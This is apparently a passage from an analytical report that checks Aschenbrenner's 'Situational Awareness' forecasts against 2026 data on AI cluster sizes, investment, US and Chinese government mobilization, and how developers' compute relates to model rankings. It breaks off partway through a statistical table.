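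The serious objection to scoring the 2026 forecast as a hit is that a site is not necessarily one training cluster. In its filing, SpaceX described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus 2, a second of the same size, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. The first two have about 280,000 H100e each, and the expansion has about 560,000. If SpaceX never joins them for one training run, the largest single cluster there is between a quarter and a little over half the size Aschenbrenner forecast. Three companies (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor) also share the site, so probably none of them has all of it. The forecast is a hit on chips, power and cost under the test set for claim 1, which counts sites, but it could be a near miss on chips under a stricter test that counts only single clusters.

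The sites did arrive late, but only by months. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five of them would pass 1 GW of facility power. Applying the usual overheads to the later records gives these results:

| Site | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | finished at about 860 MW |
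| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | still short of 1 GW |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

A delay of two to four months makes little difference to a forecast with a margin of error of a year either way, but it matters more to a developer whose rival's site opened on time.

Aschenbrenner also worried that China would outbuild the United States. So far it hasn't, at least at single sites. Ben Cottier found that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, a result listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Coverage is thinner for China than for the US, so this is weaker evidence than the American figures.

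### Sites planned for 2028

The largest site planned for 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where OpenAI is a likely user. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists one building in operation, with 369 MW of IT power, and gives May 2028 as the expected date for the full campus of eleven buildings.

| | Forecast for 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin, May 2028 | Share of the forecast |
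|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100e) | 10 million | 4.5 million | 45 percent |
| Power of the whole facility | 10 GW | 2.7 GW | 27 percent |
| Cost | hundreds of billions of dollars | $86 billion | about 57 percent of $150 billion |

The $150 billion in the last row is the cost of 10 million H100e under Aschenbrenner's assumptions about chip prices. He also repeated a rumor that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster for 2028, and Fairwater Wisconsin comes fairly close to that description.

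On power, this plan would be a miss by the standard set for claim 1, because it would reach less than a third of the forecast. On chips and cost, it would fall between a hit and a miss. Most of the difference comes from more efficient chips. Aschenbrenner allowed 1 kilowatt per H100e in every year of his table, but the Wisconsin campus should need only about 0.6, because Microsoft will fill most of it with chips that don't exist in quantity yet. At that efficiency, 10 million H100e would need 6 GW, so his power forecast was too high even if his compute forecast comes true. Only the shortfall in compute bears on the race.

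Some plans later shrank. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin campus would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027. The campus is now expected about half a year later and nearly a fifth smaller, after Microsoft replaced the original design for part of the land. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 GW and moved the capacity elsewhere, while Microsoft took over the neighboring 900 MW.

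Aschenbrenner expected developers to solve the power problem with natural gas, and many did. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get permission faster, and at least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate program will have their own gas plants. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that the first two Abilene buildings were built faster than any others Cleanview had measured, but that the Stargate sites as a group are now slower and costlier than competitors'. Developers also face public opposition. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area.

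Clusters in 2028 could be larger than current plans show, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, and builders have become fast. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW about 16 months after land clearing began, though one building already stood there. New Carlisle took 25 months and Abilene 29. A company that breaks ground in the spring of 2027 could still have a very large site running by the end of 2028. If compute at the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach about 16 million H100e by then, which is more than Aschenbrenner forecast. The known plans imply a doubling time closer to ten or eleven months.

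### Training across several sites

Developers could also close the gap by joining sites together. Aschenbrenner allowed for this, and a set of sites that trains one model would count as one cluster. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site trains a full copy of the model on a different share of the data. The sites regularly exchange and average their updates to keep the copies the same. The difficulty is moving those updates quickly enough over long distances.

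Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread across 23 data centers, each near an existing gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would be connected by 4,800 km of fiber. Each would need about 435 MW on average, and several companies have already built sites that large. The article argues against the conventional belief that pre-training needs one large contiguous site. It is a feasibility study, though, and nobody has tried a run of that size.

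Microsoft is the closest to trying. It is linking its Fairwater sites through a wide-area network called AI WAN, which Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes as distributed supercomputing. The Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses would together have about 5.3 million H100e and 3.6 GW in 2028, only about half the chips and a third of the power in the forecast.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that Stargate's seven American sites will total more than 9 GW by 2029, with none above 2.2 GW. The whole $500 billion program would have the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, as much as all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. All of Stargate would therefore be roughly the size of the single cluster that Aschenbrenner expected for 2028.

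SpaceX is aiming higher and sooner. Musk said in October 2026 that he was "highly confident" of building 10 GW in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since raised the aim to about 13 GW. Knuhtsen and his coauthors count 3.6 GW under construction at several sites, have identified more than 9 GW in all, and think the plan is possible. Even half of it would be more than any company has built in a year and a half. But 3.6 GW under construction is far short of 13 GW running, and the chips also need power when they arrive. In September, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that the company was building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems fully online.

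Even if these programs finish on time, they would be fleets of data centers spread over several states, and much of a fleet serves customers. For the forecast to come true, a developer would have to train one model across most of a 10 GW fleet. Developers may not want to do that, because several smaller runs and more experiments may be a better use of the same chips. A run spread over many sites could reach 10 GW by 2028, but it is more likely that fleets will pass 10 GW and the largest cluster won't.

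The trillion-dollar cluster, with 100 million H100e and 100 GW, is forecast for 2030, and extrapolations to that year differ widely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected $200 billion and 9 GW for June 2030. Extrapolating the faster trends since 2024 gives much higher figures. Epoch AI found that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months. If that continues from Colossus 2 to the end of 2030, the largest site will draw nearly 50 GW and cost about $1.3 trillion. It would be remarkable for the trend to last four more years, since the sites planned for 2028 are already below it.

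### The cost of a cluster and the cost of a training run

People often confuse the cost of building a cluster with the cost of training a model on it, and the difference has grown. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar forecast covered the whole cluster, partly because a developer also needs the chips for experiments and failed runs. That is a good reason to forecast construction costs, but it means the figure is not the cost of training a single model.

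| Year | Largest site | A very large training run |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $500 million (GPT-4's cluster) | about $100 million (GPT-4) |
| 2025 | $7 billion for hardware (Colossus 1, in March) | $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | about $47 billion (Colossus 2) | about $3 billion (100 days of all of Colossus 2) |

The 2026 run is hypothetical. At $8.5 million per megawatt per year, Colossus 2 costs about $10.6 billion a year to own and operate, so using the whole site for 100 days would cost $2.9 billion, or about 6 percent of what the site cost to build. At a quarter of peak speed, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in that time, six times the training compute of Grok 4. A developer would probably not spend that much on a single model while customers and researchers are waiting for the same chips.

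Training runs of a fixed size have become cheap. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site, when it was half its present size, could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. At the same yearly cost per megawatt, each run would cost about $9 million. He estimated that the Wisconsin campus could do over 225 a month by the end of 2027, although that date has since slipped.

A developer therefore doesn't need the largest site to match a very large run. With a tenth of the chips in Colossus 2, it could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. It would have far less computing capacity left for experiments, which may matter more to some companies. The gap between the two costs is one reason a correct forecast of cluster size is weak evidence about who wins.

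### Investment and revenue

Aschenbrenner expected worldwide investment in AI to reach about $500 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. Spending reached the 2026 figure on time and perhaps early. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. That is an annual rate of about $450 billion in the United States alone.

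Estimates for the whole of 2026 are higher and less reliable. *US AI Infrastructure Monitor*, Sachdeva's personal tracker, gives about $808 billion of capital spending and attributes roughly three quarters of the largest operators' spending to AI, which would put AI spending at about $600 billion. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* summarizes an August interview that put the year's capital spending at a little over $1 trillion and new capacity at 30 GW. Those two numbers are consistent, since 30 GW at $38 billion per GW is about $1.1 trillion. The interview's figures would mean that the forecast for 2027 came true a year early, while the tracker's would put 2026 close to the forecast.

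He was also about right that AI would use the equivalent of 5 percent of American electricity production in 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 20.4 GW of facility power and typically use 60 to 80 percent of it. Scaling that use up to the whole world by the sites' share of global compute gives 5 to 7 percent of American production.

AI revenue was supposed to pay for the clusters. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extended OpenAI's growth to project revenue of $100 billion a year for one company by mid-2026. To show that this was plausible, he asked whether a third of the 350 million people who pay for Microsoft Office might spend $100 a month on an AI add-on, which would bring in about $140 billion a year.

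This is the hardest of his money forecasts to score, because these companies sell AI inside office software, advertising and cloud contracts and don't publish a comparable total for it. His revenue expectations are easier to check. Isabel Juniewicz at Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Cash from all their businesses, including AI, would then no longer cover what they are building, even though they are some of the most profitable companies in the world. The clusters still arrived on schedule, with the help of borrowed money. Aschenbrenner had expected investment to outpace revenue for a while and predicted very large corporate bond sales, but he expected those sales after the $100 billion milestone.

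At $8.5 million per megawatt per year, the 15.7 GW of IT power at the tracked sites costs about $130 billion a year to own and operate. If those sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI compute, the total is near $300 billion. A company with $100 billion of AI revenue would cover about a third of the cost of existing compute. Meeting the 2028 forecast would take four times the yearly investment of 2026. Campbell Hutcheson, who studied Anthropic's buildout for Epoch AI in August, concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. That seems right for 2027, because much of the construction for that year is already under way. The sites that would have to start next year to meet the 2028 forecast depend much more on lenders believing that the revenue will come.

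## Whether governments mobilized

By December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had mobilized for AGI as Aschenbrenner forecast. The US government has helped private companies build, and since June 2026 it has controlled some of what they release. China's government directs its companies more closely, but China has about a seventh of the United States' computing power. The deadline for claim 2 is the end of 2028, so it can't be scored as a miss yet.

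### What would count as mobilization

People use "mobilization" loosely. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the construction of AI data centers as one of the largest industrial mobilizations in peacetime, with American technology companies spending about $670 billion in 2026. That fairly describes the scale, but the companies chose to spend that money and could stop, whereas Aschenbrenner forecast a project that a government would lead and largely pay for. Four tests can distinguish these two kinds of mobilization.

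| Test | What would pass | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | A government pays for a quarter or more of the leading developers' research and training compute | Science grants, loans to power plants, ordinary purchases of AI services |
| Public ownership or command | A government controls a leading developer, or officials set its research agenda | A small stake without votes, an advisory task force |
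| Pooled compute | Several developers' chips serve one national project | A state-backed data center that rents to many customers |
| Compulsory direction | Officials order companies to build or buy what the government wants | Limits on what companies may release or export |

The one-quarter threshold is arbitrary, but nothing so far has come close enough to it for the exact figure to matter. Claim 2 is a hit only if a government passes the money test and also either commands the developers or pools their chips. Compulsory direction alone isn't enough, since governments impose it on many industries without running them. A government can also help companies build, or control what they release, without moving closer to a project of its own.

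### The United States: help with building

President Trump announced OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate program at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, but the money was to come from investors. OpenAI said the first equity investors were SoftBank, Oracle, MGX and itself, with SoftBank responsible for the finances. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund helped found MGX, an investment company, so the only state behind the founding investors was foreign. Trump's contribution was a promise to use emergency declarations to help the builders get electricity.

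A week before the Stargate announcement, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites for gigawatt-scale AI data centers, with developers paying the costs. On July 23, 2025, Trump replaced that order with one that sped up environmental review for data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand or cost at least $500 million. The new order also allowed the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and tax incentives. The Energy Department then picked four of its own sites for private data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It also lent $1 billion toward restarting a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. These measures help developers, but the clusters that met the 2026 forecast, Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene, all stand on private land.

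Trump published his AI Action Plan on the same day as the permitting order. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's page about it, lists its three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The page also includes a claim close to the forecast: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". But an ecosystem consists of many competing companies, and the plan left construction to them. It also recommended that the Defense Department seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computing power in a national emergency. In a real mobilization, such agreements would let the government pool compute quickly without owning any.

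The closest thing to a government-run AI program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on November 24, 2025, with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Energy Department leads it, using the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

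The Genesis commitments equal about 1 percent of the roughly $450 billion a year that the United States was investing in AI infrastructure at the start of 2026, based on Epoch AI's figures. Aschenbrenner put the Manhattan and Apollo programs at about 0.4 percent of GDP in their peak years. That share would be nearly $130 billion today, or 25 times the Genesis commitments even if the agencies spent them all in one year. The largest machine that the Energy Department and Nvidia have announced for the laboratories would have 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or a sixth of Colossus 2's computing power. Genesis also aims to apply AI to science rather than to build AGI.

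### The United States: control over releases

The government's approach changed in June 2026. On June 2, Trump signed an order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in *Lawfare*, treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

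Commerce's action against Anthropic is the strongest use of state power over a leading American developer in this record, but it fails all four tests. For 19 days, officials decided what Anthropic could offer customers, but they did not take over its chips, pay its bills or tell its researchers what to work on.

Licensing is arguably how a government project would begin. A government that can stop a release can demand more in exchange for permission, and Aschenbrenner expected the labs to end up as something like defense contractors. But licensing could also make a project less likely, because it gives officials early access to the best models at almost no cost. The evidence so far doesn't favor either view.

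Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that in June 2026 Trump was also exploring government stakes in AI companies so that the public would share in their success. The government had already taken about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by converting subsidies into stock, without a seat on the board. Similar stakes in AI companies would bring the Treasury income but no control over research. Meanwhile, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63 percent at the start of 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates.

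In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", which at least sounds like Aschenbrenner's project. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence would lead it and that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would be members. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027. But the group's task is to settle disputes inside the administration. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes Cabinet factions that are "fiercely divided", whereas a merged national effort would need them to agree.

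In November, the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them sell abroad, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026). This pointed away from a merger, since the companies would go on competing with each other.

The Commerce Department also issued a rule that month against Chinese developers renting American chips in overseas data centers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, calls it the department's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term and reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. The rule also requires licenses for five more countries, most of them in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion to China is high. Senior officials evidently now treat compute as a matter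 of national security, but so far they have acted on that mainly by denying it to China.

### China: plans, orders and scattered chips

China's government has planned computing power as national infrastructure for years. Its best-known program, "East Data, West Computing", steers data centers toward inland regions with cheap power and land. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the program's official clusters. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) covers the program and the national compute target for 2025.

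Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives China's official computing capacity as 788 EFLOPS by June 2025, or 788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 does about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ of those, so the national total was about 800,000 H100e. Colossus 2 alone now has nearly twice that. IDC, a market research firm, projected 2,782 EFLOPS for China in 2028, or about 2.8 million H100e, while Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin should have 4.5 million by May of that year. The official count probably leaves a lot out, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, but even that is less than two sites the size of Colossus 2 would have.

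China's government has put up more public money than the American one, though mostly for chipmaking. Anthropic, which argues for stricter controls on China, wrote that the Chinese government had put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors and had set up its national chip fund years before the American export controls began. Private spending in China is far smaller than in the United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts Alibaba's planned spending at a little over $53 billion across three years, compared with $650 billion in 2026 alone for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together. The Chinese state would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year to make up the difference, and nobody has reported AI subsidies near that scale.

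China does pass the test of compulsory direction. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that the government had told domestic technology companies to limit their use of Nvidia hardware to operations abroad, while American regulators required any H200 chips sold to Chinese customers to stay inside China. Together, the two rules stopped the trade at customs, and at the time of the report Nvidia hadn't shipped any H200s under its new licenses. China's government gave up computing power to build a market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. This is a kind of industrial mobilization, but it is aimed at self-reliance and makes Chinese clusters smaller in the short run.

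The AI Futures Project expected the United States to have about five times China's compute, but thought China could stay close by concentrating its chips better. Its *Why America Wins* has China start pooling compute in 2026 and eventually put 10 of its 15 percent of the world's total into one national effort. There is no public sign of this pooling. China now has only about 10 percent of the world's compute, spread across different companies, and Huawei's own campus at Horinger probably serves many kinds of customers. The Chinese government could be pooling chips in secret, but moving two thirds of the country's supply into one project would be hard without causing visible shortages at other companies.

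### Whether China outbuilt the United States

Aschenbrenner thought China could build the largest clusters because it adds power faster than the United States does. He has been right about power so far. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese generating capacity, including a floating platform with two wind turbines as tall as a 73-story building.

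Electricity has not turned into computing power at the same rate in China and the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and counted over 24 GW of data center capacity, compared with 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026. Published estimates of the Chinese figure had differed by a factor of 15, so a count by building is an improvement. The count covers data centers of every kind, and by that measure the United States is a little over twice as large. The gap in AI compute is about sevenfold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

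Epoch AI derives these shares mostly from customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the gap is growing and that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, based on the same release. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, nearly twice its share of computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

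Smuggling is the obvious reason to doubt the Chinese figure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. If the true number were at the top of that range, China would have nearly 3 million H100e, or about 14 percent of the world's total, and the United States would still be far ahead. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts legal purchases from foreign suppliers at about another 460,000. Together, the two estimates suggest that more than half of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 came from abroad.

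*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about a single Chinese cluster. It applies the cooling model that Epoch AI uses for American sites to high-resolution satellite images of the campus. The estimate leaves out one of the three zones, which had few cooling towers, and finds that the four finished buildings in the other two could supply 286 MW of IT power. To tell whether the buildings were running, the researchers looked for water vapor above the towers and for colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when a blade moves between exposures. Three buildings showed signs of operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts only about 76 percent of those three buildings' capacity, the reported share of racks in use in the area, which gives 170 MW.

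They then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

| | Compute (H100e) | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, autumn 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | about 480 |
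| Colossus 2, December 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | about 1,180 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 MW | about 400 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, May 2028 (projected) | 4.5 million | about 2,250 MW | about 2,000 |

The study puts Horinger at 7 percent of Colossus 2, using an earlier, lower estimate for the Memphis site. With the current estimate, the share is 5.5 percent, and the top of the interval is still under 10 percent. By 2028 the share falls to about 3 percent. According to one report, a second phase could bring the Horinger campus to 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed this, and in August Epoch AI saw only one new building under construction. Horinger may not be the largest Chinese site. Cottier and Bye searched the main hubs and found two others, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, that probably match or slightly exceed it.

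Chip supply explains most of this. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. Together they would amount to about 690,000 H100e, less than half of Colossus 2, so a single site with all of them and unlimited electricity would still have been smaller than the leading American one. Aschenbrenner thought China's 7-nanometer manufacturing process was good enough, and he may have been right about quality. But he called the quantity China could produce a critical open question, and quantity turned out to be decisive.

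The shortage extends beyond China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded in May that chip production had begun to limit the worldwide buildout, since new factories take years to build. Aschenbrenner's claim that chips wouldn't be the main limit was therefore wrong for 2026 in both countries, but the error hurt his forecast for China much more, because American companies get first access to the available chips.

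Huawei falls further behind Nvidia before it starts to recover. Its bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computation from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would leave Huawei with about 1 percent of Nvidia's output, down from just under 4 percent in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory that year, it would reach only about 11 percent.

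Rhodium Group extends the comparison to 2030 under two American policies, counting the compute Chinese firms rent as well as what they own. If Trump strikes deals that let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the American advantage peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and then falls to fivefold, or to threefold if Chinese chipmaking also takes off. If the US enforces its controls strictly, the advantage doubles from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027, and by 2030 it is between fivefold and seventeenfold. The ranges are wide because much depends on Chinese factories that don't exist yet, but China doesn't catch up in any of the four scenarios. The forecast that China could outbuild the United States is therefore wrong for the largest clusters of 2026, and the sites now under construction make it very unlikely to be right for 2028.

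### What is not yet due

Aschenbrenner predicted a government project in 2027 or 2028, so the lack of one in 2026 is only weak evidence against his forecast. The forecast will have failed if, at the end of 2028, the main American developers are still independent and the federal government pays for much less than a quarter of their compute, even if officials are by then approving every major release.

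Signs that he was right would probably appear before then. Congress would have to appropriate the money, and the president's last regular budget request before the deadline is due in early 2028. A request for hundreds of billions of dollars for AI compute would be strong evidence. So would emergency use of the priority-access agreements that the Action Plan recommended, or a merger of leading developers that antitrust officials approved on national security grounds. The politics have become harder since he wrote. Democrats swept the midterm elections in November 2026, and Rhodium Group notes that they did so amid a growing public backlash against AI data centers. The Congress they will control sits until January 2029, so any bill to provide the trillions Aschenbrenner predicted would have to pass there to meet his deadline.

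## Whether developers with more compute had better models

Among the five American developers with the most compute, those with more total compute have tended to have better models, but the correlation is loose. The size of a developer's largest cluster has predicted model quality less well. SpaceXAI set the record for compute at one site in 2024 and again in 2026, yet it has never had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 its parent company leased the first of those sites to Anthropic, which had better models.

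Claim 3 concerns developers with several times a rival's compute. None of the five has had even three times as much as another, so comparing them can suggest whether the claim is true but can't settle it. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, so they provide a harder test of the claim.

### Estimating the five fleets

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years. The data centers it rents had 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia sold about a quarter earlier, to allow time for installation, and divides the added power by the power each type of chip needs. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.74 million H100e. As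 a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion into chips at typical rental prices and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

For Anthropic's 2025 figure, they had to rely on a rival. A memo from OpenAI to its investors put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Roughly half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt, so the estimate comes to 1.19 million H100e. Anthropic's cloud bill suggests a bigger gap, because it was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may pay less for its chips. The 2024 estimate uses spending alone:

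$3.58 billion a year ÷ ($1.95 per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours) = about 209,000 H100e

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI starts with the chips the parent company owns. Google owned nearly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 69 percent were probably running. Google says that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent of all running chips, which is 1.58 million H100e. Using the same method, it estimates that Meta's lab uses about half of Meta's running chips, because the rest are used to rank posts and advertisements. Both shares are based mostly on judgment.

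SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate, because SpaceX has described its sites in securities filings. Colossus 1 and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the company probably rented or owned about 60,000 more elsewhere. Adding a small allowance in case the second phase started early brings the median estimate to 635,000.

| Compute fleet (H100e) | December 2024, median and 90% range | December 2025, median and 90% range |
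|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1,740,000 (1,250,000–2,190,000) |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1,580,000 (1,010,000–2,550,000) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,720,000) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 996,000 (606,000–1,640,000) |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) |

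Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents in December 2023 and that its fleet grew 17-fold over the next two years. The range of estimates for DeepMind is wide enough that it could have had the largest fleet in either 2024 or 2025. Going by the median estimates, the largest fleet was 2.1 times the size of the smallest at the end of 2024 and 2.7 times at the end of 2025.

### Ranking the models

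ECI scores for individual models come from a data set Epoch AI compiled on September 1, 2026. The table shows the best score each developer had reached by each date.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142.7 (o1) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 135.2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
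| Anthropic | 134.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| SpaceXAI | 130.8 (Grok-2) | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |
| Meta | 129.0 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of two or three points, so some of the ranks could almost as easily be reversed. The scores also change when Epoch AI adds results, because it fits all models and benchmarks together. In an earlier version of the data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's best model at the end of 2025.

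The lead has changed hands since August. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in September with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). The record was about six points above the trend line that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models, or roughly five months of progress at the usual rate.

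Google released new Gemini 4 models in the same weeks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks and called Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated. August is therefore the latest date with a full set of comparable scores. The November results show who leads but not how the others rank.

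### Comparing the two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of developers and d is the difference between a developer's two ranks. Developers need time to turn chips into models, so the fairest comparison sets the fleets of December 2025 against the models of August 2026.

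| | Rank by fleet, December 2025 | Rank by model, August 2026 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, and n × (n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120. So ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/120 = 0.6.

That looks like moderate agreement among very few developers. The five developers' models can be ranked in 120 orders, all equally likely if compute had nothing to do with quality. Only one order matches the fleet ranking perfectly and only one reverses it, so chance would produce one or the other 1.7 percent of the time. Swapping two neighbors in a perfect match lowers ρ to 0.9, and chance would produce a result at least that extreme, in either direction, 8.3 percent of the time. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal can therefore pass a two-sided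 test at the usual 5 percent level.

| Fleets | Best models | ρ | Probability of a result at least this extreme by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2024 | 0.6 | 35% |
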